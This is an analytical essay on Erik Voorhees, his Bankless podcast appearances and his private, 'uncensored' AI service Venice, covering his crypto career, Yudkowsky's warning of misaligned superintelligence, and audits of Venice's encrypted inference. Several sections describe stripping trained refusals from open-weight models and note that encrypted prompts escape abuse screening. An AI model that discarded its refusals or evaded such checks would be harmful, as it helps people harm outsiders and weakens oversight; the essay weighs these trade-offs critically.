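# Erik Voorhees and the Bankless podcast on free and decentralized AI

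## Voorhees, Bankless and the hosts' first AI episodes, up to April 2024

Erik Voorhees is an American entrepreneur who built Bitcoin businesses for more than a decade before founding an AI service called Venice in May 2024. He believes people should be able to use AI privately, without a company or government deciding what it may tell them. He has argued for this on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman.

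A crypto show was a natural place for the argument. Cryptocurrency started as a way to hold and send money without a bank, and its supporters had spent years considering what happens to people who must rely on an intermediary. Chatbots put AI companies in a similar position, because the companies can record what users ask and decide which questions get an answer.

### Bitcoin, ShapeShift and the regulators

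Voorhees came to Bitcoin through politics. He told Max Raskin, in *Interview with Erik Voorhees*, that he first read about it in May 2011 in New Hampshire. He had moved there to join the Free State Project, a plan to gather 20,000 libertarians in one small state to influence its politics. He could not program, and the technical paper that introduced Bitcoin made him feel "like an idiot". Bitcoin appealed to him because anyone could send money anywhere and nobody could stop it. He was not part of the cypherpunk movement, which has sought since the early 1990s to protect privacy by building cryptographic tools. He thinks Bitcoin's unknown inventor came from that movement.

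In 2012, while doing marketing for a Bitcoin payments start-up, Voorhees launched a gambling site called Satoshi Dice. It consisted of a public list of Bitcoin addresses, each with its own odds. Players sent coins to an address and got back either winnings or a tiny payment that signalled a loss. They could use cryptography to check that the odds were as stated. The site had no licence and took bets from any country. Voorhees says it produced more than half of all Bitcoin transactions in the currency's first years.

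He also sold shares in it. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC 2014), found that Voorhees had offered shares in Satoshi Dice and a smaller venture to the public without registering them. The Satoshi Dice sales raised 50,600 bitcoins, worth about $722,659 at the time. (Voorhees told Raskin he remembered it as $100,000.) Investors later got back 45,500 bitcoins, by then worth some $3.8 million. Voorhees paid just over $50,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed not to take part in any unregistered share issue paid for in cryptocurrency for five years. He concluded that there had been no crime because the investors had made money and so there was no victim. He told Raskin that he objects to such rules more because he finds them unethical than because they are a nuisance, and that the SEC need not exist so long as fraud is illegal.

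His next company, ShapeShift, followed the collapse of Mt. Gox, an exchange that had lost some $400 million of its customers' money. ShapeShift swapped one cryptocurrency for another without taking deposits. A user sent in one coin, and the company sent a different one to the user's own wallet. Voorhees sees custody as the core of Bitcoin. He told Raskin that people who leave coins with an exchange are at the mercy of that company and the government that controls it.

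ShapeShift did not hold its customers' money, but the authorities could still press the company because every trade went through it. According to the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2025), ShapeShift was the only counterparty to every trade, sold from its own stock, ran the operation from Denver and had at least some of its users' internet addresses. In 2018 ShapeShift began to check its customers' identities, and it lost 95% of its business, according to Blockworks' *Why Erik Voorhees Transitioned ShapeShift into a DAO*. The same year the Wall Street Journal traced about $90 million of suspected criminal money through 46 exchanges. About $9 million of it had gone through ShapeShift, more than through any other exchange based in the US, according to The Block's *WSJ investigates ShapeShift's role in cryptocurrency money laundering*. Crowdfund Insider's *Erik Voorhees, CEO of ShapeShift,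 Defends Against Money Laundering Accusations* reported that Voorhees called the claims "factually incorrect and deceptive". A later analysis requested by ShapeShift put the suspect sum below $3 million, according to CoinDesk's *WSJ's ShapeShift Exposé Overstated Money Laundering by $6 Million, Analysis Says*.

Voorhees responded by removing the company as an intermediary. In January 2021 ShapeShift stopped trading with its customers and began passing their orders to decentralized exchanges, which are programs running on a blockchain. That July it announced that it would dissolve its corporate structure and hand the project to token holders. The SEC (2024) later charged ShapeShift with acting as an unregistered securities dealer in its earlier business, and the company settled for $275,000. Two SEC commissioners dissented in *On Today's Episode of As the Crypto World Turns*, pointing out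 that the order did not say which of the at least 79 assets on the platform were securities and did not allege that anyone was harmed.

Voorhees's slogan through these years was the separation of money and state. Bitcoin Magazine's *Erik Voorhees* records him explaining it at a Texas conference by analogy with religion. States once managed their subjects' faith, he argued, until people decided that something so personal was not the state's to control. Money shapes a life at least as much as faith does, so a state monopoly on money is immoral too. The analogy is weak because the supply of money may affect other people's wages in a way that one person's religion does not. Voorhees also conceded to Raskin that nearly all economists outside the small Austrian school think the money supply must grow with the economy. He still reused the form of the argument, and from 2024 he spoke of a "separation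 of mind and state".

### Bankless and the debate of October 2022

Adams introduces Bankless as a show about "internet money and internet finance", and the name refers to its advice that listeners learn to do without banks. Voorhees was a regular guest before he became involved in AI, and the hosts plainly liked what he stood for. In January 2021 he came on to explain how ShapeShift had removed its identity checks, and the listed topics also included "deplatforming". He returned that July for *Introducing ShapeShift DAO* (2021), whose show notes suggested that the move might pave the way "for all legacy corporations".

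His best-known appearance was a debate with Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the large crypto exchange FTX. On 19 October 2022 Bankman-Fried published draft standards for the industry to adopt while it waited for federal law. The two men were soon arguing on social media. Roberts (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried, Erik Voorhees and the battle for crypto's soul*, presented this as a quarrel over how to respond to coming regulation. They argued mostly about decentralized finance, or DeFi, which is financial services that run as programs on a blockchain instead of through a firm. Bankman-Fried wanted the programs to stay free, but he was willing to let the government license American websites that ordinary customers use to reach them. He also thought the industry should respect US sanctions lists.

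Voorhees (2022) replied the next day in *A Response to SBF and Principled Crypto Regulation*. He did not object to standards that companies adopt voluntarily, and ShapeShift had itself kept a shared blacklist of stolen funds since 2016. He objected to rules enforced by the state, above all the licensing of websites. He argued that perhaps one person in a hundred can use a blockchain program directly, so if everyone else needs a licensed website to reach it, the program's freedom is of no use to them.

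Voorhees and Bankman-Fried debated on Bankless for a little over two hours on Friday 28 October, with Adams as host. Adams called Voorhees a "crypto libertarian philosopher", according to The Defiant's *SBF Defends Regulation Proposals in Two-Hour Debate*. Bankman-Fried argued that regulation was coming regardless, that openness comes in degrees, and that giving way on websites could protect what mattered most. Voorhees answered that agreeing the heart is important is no reason to let someone chop off the arms and legs. He also said New York had heard plenty from the industry and still imposed a "monstrous" licence for crypto exchanges. Towards the end, they argued each other's case for almost nine minutes, going by the timestamps in Bankless' *SBF vs. Erik Voorhees*.

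Voorhees had a strong moral example against sanctions, but his own record on them was awkward. In his essay, he objected that OFAC's rules forbid Americans to trade with any of Iran's 83 million people, including the women then protesting against its government, and concluded that OFAC "deserves repeal". Three years later, OFAC announced that between December 2016 and October 2018 ShapeShift had made 17,183 trades, worth about $12.6 million, with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, nearly all of them in Iran. The company had screened nobody for sanctions until it received a subpoena. It paid $750,000, and OFAC classed the case as non-egregious. Bankless covered the fine in *Defunct ShapeShift Exchange Fined $750K by U.S. Treasury Over Sanctions Violations*.

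Online opinion held that Voorhees won the debate. Donovan Choy, who reviewed it in Bankless' *The Most Important Debate in Crypto*, gave that verdict less weight because most of the audience already believed in DeFi. Choy saw no contradiction in thinking that licensed websites would be a disaster and that Bankman-Fried's compromise might be the best deal available. Within two weeks FTX had collapsed, and the notes to *The Collapse of FTX* (2022) list Voorhees among the guests on Bankless's livestream about it. The collapse strongly supported his warnings about leaving money with an exchange, but it did not settle the argument about websites. Voorhees had not seen it coming. His essay had called FTX "an inspiring achievement" and assumed that its founder was acting in good faith.

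### Yudkowsky and Mostaque

The Bankless hosts' education in AI began in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, when they invited Eliezer Yudkowsky onto the podcast. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works to prevent harm from advanced AI. The hosts expected to talk about chatbots and then about crypto. Yudkowsky told them that ChatGPT posed no danger, but that a sufficiently capable successor would probably kill everyone.

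Yudkowsky defined a superintelligence as a system that outdoes all of humanity at every mental task. People could not predict its individual moves, just as an amateur cannot predict those of a chess program, but they could predict that it would achieve its goal. To explain why that goal might not be the one its designers intended, he pointed to evolution, which selected humans purely for passing on their genes but produced creatures that like ice cream and use contraception. Training an AI to do something, he argued, likewise gives no assurance that it will want that thing in new circumstances. An AI with some other goal could destroy people without hating them, because it could use the matter they are made of. In his account, engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure with a superintelligence to learn from it.

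Adams pushed back with what he called the questions of his ten-year-old self. He asked why people should not build many good AIs to fight the bad ones, and Yudkowsky said nobody knows how to build a good one. Adams also asked why countries should not agree to be careful, as they had with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said that would be much harder, because nobody can calculate how powerful an AI must be before it becomes dangerous, and the heads of the main laboratories seemed to him contemptuous of the problem. In a follow-up session, Adams asked why an AI would not simply leave Earth and let people be, a question he and Hoffman had discussed after the recording. Yudkowsky replied that getting an AI to care about people even slightly is as hard as getting it to care completely. Much of his case depends on this claim, which he supported with an analogy to writing software rather than with evidence.

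By then the hosts had dropped their plan to finish with crypto and the metaverse, which Adams said on air now felt pointless. In an introduction recorded afterwards, he warned listeners that the episode had left him shaken and admitted that he did not know enough to disagree with Yudkowsky. So the episode documents what Adams and Hoffman had heard, but is poor evidence of whether that was true. Yudkowsky gave them the names of people who disputed his view, including the researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson.

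Fourteen months later, on 8 April 2024, the hosts heard a different worry from Emad Mostaque, who had just left Stability AI, the company he founded and the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The notes to Bankless' *AI Power Wars* (2024) quote his reason for leaving as "you can't beat centralized AI with more centralized AI". Centralized AI here means AI whose models, computers, user data and rules are controlled by one company or a few. Decentralized AI spreads some or all of those four among independent parties, so the term means little until a speaker specifies which. Mostaque's programme covered at least three, with open-source models, distributed computing infrastructure and a new governance structure. The conversation also covered what crypto could contribute. The show had its own interest in that question, since its sponsors included a crypto exchange and its notes disclose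 that Bankless writers hold crypto assets.

### Who controls a model

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training. Control over the model depends on who has that file and whose computer runs it. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference, and whoever operates the computer can ordinarily read both the question and the answer. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run it, keeping their questions on their own machine. Few people own hardware that can run the largest models, though, so most use even open-weight models through a company's website. Voorhees had described the same situation in DeFi in 2022.

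That company can also shape the answers. It can put a system prompt before the user's text, with instructions about tone, role and forbidden subjects that are often hidden from the user. A model may refuse to answer because of these instructions, a separate filter the company has added, or its training. Voorhees calls much of this censorship. Someone who downloads the weights avoids the company's system prompt and filter, but the model will still have any refusals the developer trained into it, and removing those usually means altering the weights.

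Yudkowsky feared AI that nobody controls. If that is the danger, it matters little who builds the machine first, and the remedy is to build less. When asked what he would do with unlimited power for a decade, he said he would shut down the large computing clusters. Mostaque complained that too few people control AI, and the remedy for that is to distribute models and computers more widely. A person can hold both fears, and Mostaque later told Shapira in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It* that he put the chance of AI doom at 50%. The remedies are harder to combine, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Yudkowsky had told the hosts that even an AI with careful limits would end in disaster if somebody copied it and removed the limits, and that OpenAI's founders had made a terrible mistake in treating openness as the cure.

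The two remedies conflict over only some models. Yudkowsky was content for people to run ChatGPT as often as they liked, and his argument is not an objection to giving away a model that is too weak to be dangerous. But he also said that nobody knows at what point models become dangerous, and without that knowledge a developer cannot tell which ones are safe to release.

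## Voorhees's argument against censored and centralized AI, from May 2024

Voorhees launched Venice a month after Mostaque appeared on Bankless, and he spent much of 2024 explaining on podcasts why people needed it. He does not seem to have done so on Bankless. At the end of January 2026, Bankless' *Guest Directory* listed his latest episode as a November 2023 one about THORChain, a network for swapping coins between blockchains. But the directory listed only two episodes with him, and he had been on at least five times, so he may have discussed AI in an unlisted one.

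He also made his case on other shows. On 14 May 2024 he and Teana Baker-Taylor, Venice's chief operating officer, talked for 78 minutes on Laura Shin's crypto podcast, Unchained, in *Erik Voorhees' New Venture* (2024). That summer Whittemore interviewed him for The AI Daily Brief, an AI news podcast, in *What Freedom Means In the Age of AI*. Two more interviews came out on 14 October: The Block's *It doesn’t matter if AI scares you, it’s inevitable* (2024), again alongside Baker-Taylor, and an hour with Tom Shaughnessy of Delphi Digital, a crypto research firm. In March 2026 he joined the panel of crypto investors on Unchained's *The Chopping Block*.

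These were mostly friendly settings. Four of the five shows are crypto shows, and The AI Daily Brief offered its listeners 20% off Venice's paid plan. Voorhees was selling a product while he defended the principle behind it. The shows' published notes summarize him largely in the hosts' words, so they are better evidence of his themes than of his exact reasoning.

Taken together, the interviews contain an argument in four steps:

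1. People increasingly use AI to find things out and think them through, so whoever sets a model's refusals and system prompt influences what they think.
2. AI companies store those conversations, which thieves can steal, governments can demand and the companies can exploit.
3. Regulation adds the state's power to the companies' power, so people need a "separation of mind and state".
4. Open-weight models and cryptocurrency let people use AI without depending on either.

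### Refusals and censorship

According to Unchained's notes, Voorhees and Baker-Taylor complained that chatbots could be "absurdly politically correct", for instance by refusing to make pictures of white people. Google's Gemini had done this in February 2024, shortly before Voorhees launched Venice, and had also drawn German soldiers of the Second World War as a racially mixed group. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. Users had not asked for this tuning, and Google had not told them about it.

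The example also shows what competition can do. After widespread ridicule, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people at all, about three weeks after launching the feature, and anyone who wanted such a picture could use a rival. That kind of pressure works when only one company refuses a request, but it does much less when all the large developers refuse it. Customers also can't switch products to avoid a rule they don't know exists.

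Voorhees's own principles make it hard for him to call a chatbot's refusals "censorship". In 2022 he had no objection to standards that companies adopt voluntarily, and ShapeShift had kept a blacklist. A chatbot company that declines to write something is using the same freedom. To object, he has to add that customers have too few alternatives, that the company hides its rules or that a government influences them. On Unchained he and Baker-Taylor raised the possibility of government influence, suggesting that AI companies might want to please the Chinese government in order to enter its market. This was a risk, not something they said had happened. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the two competitors named in the notes, offered its chatbot in mainland China at the time.

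The word also covers very different cases. A model that won't explain one side of an election keeps an idea from the user, while a model that won't write ransomware keeps a tool from the user that would harm people outside the conversation. The claim that AI shapes thought is a good reason to worry about the first refusal but hardly any reason to worry about the second. Voorhees could reply that somebody has to draw the line, and that whoever draws it has exactly the power he fears. Some cases are hard, since a question about poisons may come from a novelist or a poisoner. But his reply would support drawing the line narrowly and in public rather than having no line.

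Slanted answers may shape users' thinking more than refusals do, because someone who gets a refusal knows it and can ask elsewhere, but may not notice a slant. The further reading for the Unchained episode included an MIT Technology Review article on research into racism in language models. The researchers found that training on human feedback taught models to avoid openly racist remarks but left a hidden prejudice against speakers of African American English. This supports Voorhees's suspicion that a company's adjustments can make a model look better than it is. It also counts against the idea that removing the adjustments makes a model neutral, because the prejudice came from the text the model was trained on.

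Venice sometimes overlooks this when it makes its case in public. In *The Future of AI*, a seven-minute talk at the Ethereum conference Devcon, Baker-Taylor (2024) argued that no company or government should be able to "monopolize or contextualize truth". Competing models can prevent a monopoly, but nobody can prevent the contextualizing, because every developer chooses what text to train on and every operator chooses which model to offer first.

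Even if alternatives exist, people may not use them. The Unchained notes compare Venice's task with DuckDuckGo's, a search engine that promises privacy and has a far smaller market share than Google. Most people may stay with Google because they do not mind what it does, in which case Voorhees is wrong about how much they value an alternative. Or they may mind but stay out of habit. He would then be right that a dominant company has lasting influence, but a new website would free only the few who go looking for it.

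### Stored conversations

The case for privacy is stronger. On Unchained, Voorhees and Baker-Taylor called the big companies' records "honeypots", meaning stores of information valuable enough to attract hackers. A chat history can reveal more than a list of searches, because people explain their circumstances to a chatbot and answer its questions. Venice addressed this risk by not keeping the conversations.

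Voorhees knew from experience that a government can use any data a company keeps. ShapeShift had kept some of its users' IP addresses, which counted against it when OFAC investigated its trades with Iran. AI users faced a similar risk in May 2025, when a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. The order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete those chats, even though the users had done nothing wrong and were not parties to the case. The order lapsed that September.

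But privacy and freedom from refusals are separate benefits. A company could keep no records and still run a model that refuses many requests, or record everything and refuse nothing. A person could therefore accept all of Voorhees's points about honeypots without accepting his argument against censorship. The Block's outline of the episode lists a nine-minute chapter called "Freedom vs Privacy", one of the longest.

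The two goods are connected where companies try to detect abuse. A developer that keeps records can notice that one customer has spent a week asking, in small, harmless-looking pieces, how to break into a hospital's computers. An operator that keeps no records can judge each request only as it arrives. Voorhees's position means accepting that loss to protect everyone else's privacy, much as supporters of encrypted messaging do. Whether the trade is good depends on how much harm a model can help a person do, so the trade gets worse as models improve.

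Users also cannot check whether a remote computer has kept their conversations. By 2026 Voorhees was describing "provable privacy" as a Sisyphean technical challenge, according to the notes to *The Chopping Block*. Without such proof, customers who leave a large company because they distrust its promises still have to trust a smaller company's promises.

### Regulation and the "separation of mind and state"

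Voorhees extended his argument from companies to governments partly through recent arrests, in which governments held the makers of a tool responsible for what other people did with it. In April 2024 the United States charged the founders of Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin wallet with privacy features, with money laundering. It was already prosecuting the makers of Tornado Cash, a program that hides where coins came from. He and Baker-Taylor discussed both cases on Unchained. That August the French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, over crimes its users had committed and his company's failure to help investigators. Whittemore and Voorhees discussed that arrest along with SB 1047, a Californian AI bill.

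SB 1047 would have brought a form of that responsibility to AI. It would have covered very large models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or disasters costing at least $500 million. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Voorhees spoke to Whittemore about the risk of centralizing AI under government control and presented decentralized, open-source AI as the alternative.

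On its face, SB 1047 is a poor example of the state interfering with what people think, because it dealt with catastrophes and would have let a chatbot discuss any political subject. It is also a poor example of companies and the state joining forces, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. A defender of Voorhees can fairly answer that large companies often fight a rule and then profit from it, because they can afford lawyers that their small competitors cannot. That reply is weaker here because the bill's threshold was $100 million in training costs, and no small competitor was spending that much on a model.

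Voorhees's argument is stronger for open-weight models. The bill would have required a developer to consider what others might do with an altered copy of its model, so a cautious company might have stopped publishing weights. Voorhees told Delphi Digital that humanity would face one of its biggest dangers if people came to believe that open-source AI was "too dangerous" and governments then banned or severely restricted it.

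His whole argument depends on this fear. As a libertarian, he expects customers to discipline companies by leaving them. But if customers can leave, the companies' refusals are a nuisance and no great threat to free thought, and if they cannot, keeping the state out will not free them from the companies. His case against the AI companies therefore works only if open-weight models let customers leave now and governments will take away that freedom by restricting those models.

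"Separation of mind and state" extends Voorhees's earlier comparison of money to religion, and the comparison fits AI better than it fit money, because asking a question and reading the answer is about as private as an act of faith. But the separation of church and state never exempted churches from fire regulations or fraud laws, and AI does more than answer questions. Voorhees himself looked forward to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, using cryptocurrency as their main money. An agent that spends money and writes to strangers affects other people, and governments have always regulated such conduct by humans.

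### Open-weight models and crypto as the way out

If a developer publishes a model's weights, several companies can run the same model, and a customer who dislikes one company's rules can take the same questions to another. Crypto payments add a second protection. A customer can pay without giving a name, and no bank or card network can cut off a service that it finds distasteful. A third idea was still a plan in May 2024. Voorhees and Baker-Taylor intended Venice to draw eventually on Morpheus, a network meant to obtain computing power for AI from many independent owners, or on something similar. (The same Unchained notes introduce Venice as already "powered by a decentralized crypto network".)

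Publishing the weights means that no single company controls the model. But people who use the model through a website still depend on the website operator's computers, data handling and rules, even if they pay in crypto. Voorhees's 2022 argument about licensed websites applies here too. It is a good reason to build a permissive website for AI, but it also means that a government that wanted to restrict open-weight models could start with the website, as regulators had done with ShapeShift.

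The remedy also depends on large companies. Training a leading model costs far more than running one, and in 2024 the best open-weight models came from Meta and a few other well-funded developers. If these companies stopped releasing them, which they could do at any time, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would fall behind the companies' private models.

Publishing a model doesn't keep politics out of it either, although Baker-Taylor described open-source, uncensored and decentralized AI as "impervious to political fancy and ideology". Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 with open weights, and R1 avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated the Chinese government's line. The American company Perplexity then retrained a copy to answer such questions and published that too. The real but more modest advantage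 of open weights is that outsiders with enough skill and money can remove a government's preferences from a model, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with ChatGPT.

### AI "rights"

Retraining a model to remove its refusals would be stranger if the model had interests of its own. The longest chapter of The Block's podcast episode, at almost eleven minutes, was about AI "rights", and the Delphi Digital conversation also covered human rights and consciousness. The notes to *The Chopping Block* describe Venice as committed to "free speech for LLMs" (large language models). The phrase could mean that people should be free to get any text they want from a model, or that the model should be free to speak.

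Only the first meaning supports Voorhees's argument. He treats a model as something like a printing press and objects to refusals because they frustrate the person using it. If models had rights, a refusal might be the model's own choice, and a company that trained it not to refuse would be silencing it. Voorhees can defend users' freedom without settling whether a machine could have rights, but he needs to avoid invoking the moral force of free speech for the machine while treating it as property.

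### Whether "inevitable" answers a warning of catastrophe

The Block took the title of its October 2024 episode from the idea that AI will come whether or not it frightens people, and an early chapter is called "AI is like Bitcoin but scarier". That idea is some argument against a government that hopes to abolish chatbots. It doesn't answer a person who expects a disaster, because a disaster can be inevitable too, and the people it threatens still want to know how bad it will be.

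The argument also doesn't distinguish between AI continuing to exist and AI becoming more powerful. Some form of AI will certainly continue to exist, since thousands of people hold copies of open-weight models and no police force could find them all. That doesn't mean somebody must train every more powerful model that is technically possible, or that the developer must publish it. The comparison with Bitcoin is weakest here, because Bitcoin was hard to stop when ordinary people could run it on ordinary computers, whereas training a leading model takes buildings full of specialized chips, which a government can find. Yudkowsky had wanted to shut down those buildings, not stop people from using chatbots.

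The remark to Delphi Digital is a better reply because it sets the danger of open-source AI against the danger of banning it. A ban might leave the technology to a few companies and governments that nobody could check. Voorhees regards that as a danger to humanity in its own right, and people with no interest in crypto share the worry. But he said the danger was that people would become convinced open-source AI is too dangerous, and they would be right if a published model could help a small group kill millions. His reply works only if such a model is unlikely, or if many competing AIs would protect people from the worst of them. Yudkowsky had already rejected the idea of such protection when Adams raised it in 2023.

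## How private, uncensored and decentralized Venice has been, 2024 to 2026

Voorhees wants people to leave the large AI companies for Venice, which is mainly an intermediary. Customers send questions through a website, an app or an API (which lets other programs use Venice), and Venice passes them to models that other companies built, running mostly on computers that other companies own. How private Venice is and how often it refuses requests therefore depend partly on companies its customers never deal with.

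### Privacy by promise

In the original design, a user's question went over an encrypted connection to Venice's proxy, a server that removed the user's identity and passed the question to a hired company. That company ran the model on its graphics processors (GPUs) and sent back the answer. The user's browser stored the conversation, and Venice kept no copy.

The encryption protected a user's question only while it travelled between machines. Venice's proxy could read the question while relaying it, and so could the company running the model. According to NEAR AI (2026), which later supplied Venice with more secure computers, the GPU receives the text of the current conversation but not the user's name or earlier chats. A question that mentions an employer or an unusual illness can still identify the user.

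Voorhees admitted that users had to take Venice's privacy on trust. In a conversation Venice hosted on 20 March 2026, transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *Venice Verifiable Privacy* (2026), he said Venice had always been private but "we didn't have a way to prove that".

Events that November showed how such trust can fail, since an intermediary that keeps no data can still send its customers' questions to a company that leaks them. Researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing fake login details that would alert the researchers if anyone used them. At least three companies that run models showed signs of a leak, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter, which passes requests to many such companies much as Venice does, dropped three of them. It also stopped describing 125 of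 its connections to models as keeping no data.

### The four modes of 2026

In March 2026 Venice added two modes that were meant to replace some of this trust with proof. Venice's *Privacy* sets out the four modes it now offers, which differ in who can read a prompt:

| Mode | Who can read the prompt | What the user relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous | Venice's proxy and the model's provider | Promises from both |
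| Private | Venice's proxy and the company running the model | Venice's promise and its contracts |
| TEE | Venice's proxy and the code in a sealed processor | Venice's promise, then a hardware proof |
| End-to-end encrypted | By design, only the code in sealed processors | A hardware proof, if the user's software checks it |

Anonymous mode gives access to closed models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Venice hides the customer's identity, but the model's developer still receives the question and may keep it. The documentation for OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents that can use Venice, warns that these models are "not fully private". Private mode, which is close to the 2024 design, is the default according to the podcast Own Your Mind, so most users probably still rely on promises of privacy.

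A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a sealed part of a processor meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's owner. To prove which code it is running, the chip signs a statement called an attestation, and the user's software can check the signature against the chip maker's records. In plain TEE mode, the prompt still reaches Venice as readable text, according to Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models*, so NEAR AI's announcement was too broad in saying that neither company would see anything. The announcement also promised image models, but Venice's guide limits both new modes to text.

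End-to-end encryption is meant to keep Venice, too, from reading prompts and answers. The user's software requests the attestation and includes a random number so that an old one can't be reused. It then encrypts the prompt with the sealed machine's key. Venice forwards the encrypted prompt to the machine, which decrypts it, runs the model, and returns the answer encrypted with a key that the user's software created.

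Venice's sample code checks the random number but otherwise relies on Venice's own server to confirm that the attestation is valid. A developer who copies the code is therefore still trusting Venice, which could in principle supply a false key and read the prompts. However, the guide advises developers to verify the chip's signature themselves before using the code seriously.

Users of the encrypted mode also lose web search, memory and some tools, because those features need readable text outside the sealed machine. Voorhees said in the March conversation that privacy should be the default and that people should give it up only when they do not need it, but users have to choose the encrypted mode, which is Venice's strongest protection.

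### What outside reviewers found

Juraj Bednar (2026), a Slovak cypherpunk who wrote software for using the encrypted mode, audited the mode that August. Prompts went to a sealed machine run by Phala, another of Venice's partners. That machine checked a second one before passing the text on. Bednar concluded that Venice could not read the prompts but Phala might be able to. The attestation did not show whether someone had installed a login key on the first machine, and nobody had verified the software that served the model on the second. If the second machine failed its check, the first recorded the failure and sent the prompt anyway.

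The finding about Venice held only until November, when a researcher known as KTibow reported that the key used to encrypt the answer is sent unencrypted through Venice's server, which rewrites that part of every request. An insider or an intruder could therefore substitute another key and read the answer. KTibow added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat the conversation, which would expose the user's prompts too. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that four volunteer reviews had missed the flaw since March, including two by Bednar and one by Miller. Miller knew of only one professional audit of the underlying software, from 2025.

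These findings undercut Voorhees's claim at the launch that users no longer needed to trust Venice because they could "just trust math". Users were also trusting the design of Venice's software, the way Phala had set up its machines and the few volunteers who had time to check them. The findings do not show that anyone at Venice read a customer's conversation.

### Why proof is hard

In the 20 March conversation, Voorhees explained part of the difficulty that Unchained's notes call "Sisyphean". He said that offering privacy is technically easy, because a company just has to avoid saving the prompts. The hard part for Venice was that it could not learn from its users. It did not know who they were or which models worked best for which questions, and its competitors use that kind of information to improve their products.

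Illia Polosukhin, the founder of NEAR AI, said in the same conversation that proving privacy also makes failures harder to diagnose. AI hardware and software fail constantly, and when a request crashes inside a sealed machine, engineers cannot see the prompt and have to guess the cause. He also said the technology had been practical for only about a year.

That helps explain why operators leave themselves ways to look inside, which intruders can also use. Miller says Phala was apparently one of the three companies OpenRouter dropped. Intruders got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard and reached a server running in a mode that let developers bypass the protection. Miller thinks the sealed hardware would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

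NEAR AI had a different failure the same month, when an intruder exploited a flaw in the software that served its models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. It is not clear whether any of those requests came from Venice's customers. An attestation identifies the code a machine is running but does not show that the code is free of mistakes.

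Even when the text is encrypted, there is still a record of who used the service and when. Venice says it may process account or wallet identifiers, the time of each request, the model used, IP addresses and device details. It needs some of this for billing and preventing abuse. But IP addresses, which had already counted against ShapeShift, could show a government who was using Venice even if it never learned what they asked.

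### What "uncensored" covers

Venice can leave out filters that another company would add, and SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) reports that it strips out many of them. Venice can also write a permissive system prompt. It adds one by default, which developers can switch off.

Venice worked with a development team called Dolphin to remove refusals that come from a model's training. They produced Venice Uncensored, a version of an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. A Bankless article about the service introduced Venice Uncensored as the default model for text, at a time when Venice offered five models.

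By July 2026 Venice offered more than 200 models, only some of them uncensored. Claude and GPT still refuse requests on Venice that their developers trained them to refuse, because Venice has no access to their weights. The encrypted mode does not guarantee an unfiltered model either. The examples in Venice's guide are Qwen and GLM, two Chinese model families, and encryption does not change what their developers trained them to say.

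Fewer refusals also help people who want to do harm. Venice conceded to SiliconANGLE that its lighter guardrails raise questions about misuse, and said it builds in some safeguards against illegal activity. That description is too vague to show what Venice blocks. Anyone who objects to Google's hidden adjustments to Gemini should also want Venice to list exactly what it restricts.

Privacy limits those safeguards. Venice can screen a prompt that reaches it as readable text, but not one that it forwards in encrypted form. Any check on the content of an encrypted prompt has to happen inside the sealed machine or in the model itself, so a model altered to refuse nothing might have no check at all. Venice could still close an account that behaved oddly, but it would have to judge by the number and timing of requests.

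### What Venice has decentralized

Venice is most decentralized in its models, which come from many independent developers. If one developer's model gives slanted answers, a customer can try another without leaving the site. Venice still decides which models to list, and it adds and retires them often.

The computers belong to several owners, but Venice chooses them. Venice's privacy page once said the company forwarded requests to "a collection of decentralized providers", and Bankless also described Venice as using a decentralized network instead of centralized servers. These providers are closer to subcontractors, since every request goes through Venice's proxy first.

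In 2024, Venice hoped to eventually draw on Morpheus, a network that was supposed to make it more decentralized. Computer owners earn a crypto token for answering AI requests on Morpheus, so no single company would choose who could take part. This would make the network harder to shut down but not necessarily more private, because more strangers would own machines that could read users' questions. Own Your Mind classed both Morpheus and Venice's Private mode as services whose privacy depended on policy.

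Venice now plans to use its new funding to buy GPUs and build its own data centres. That could improve privacy by removing an outside company that can read prompts in Private mode, but it would also give Venice control of both the proxy and the computers behind it.

User data is more decentralized, at least for conversations in the app, because each person's history stays on their own device. Venice keeps the billing and usage records.

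Venice also sets the limits within which it serves users, and it can change them. This does not fit Voorhees's claim in March 2026 that an AI must serve its user, the company running it or the state, and can serve only one of them. Voorhees also predicted that governments would not tolerate private AI as it grew, and that European governments would ban it before the United States did. If he is right, a single company that handles every request is an obvious target. ShapeShift had been in that position, and Voorhees responded by dissolving the company.

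### How locked tokens become inference

Venice's tokens decentralize ownership of claims on its computing power. VVV is a crypto token that holders can lock up, or stake, for rewards and access to inference. Staking originally gave them a share of Venice's API capacity in proportion to their stake, so the amount they received changed as others staked or unstaked. In August 2025 Venice added a second token, DIEM. Each DIEM gives its holder a fixed $1 of API credit every day, with no end date, and people can create one only by locking staked VVV.

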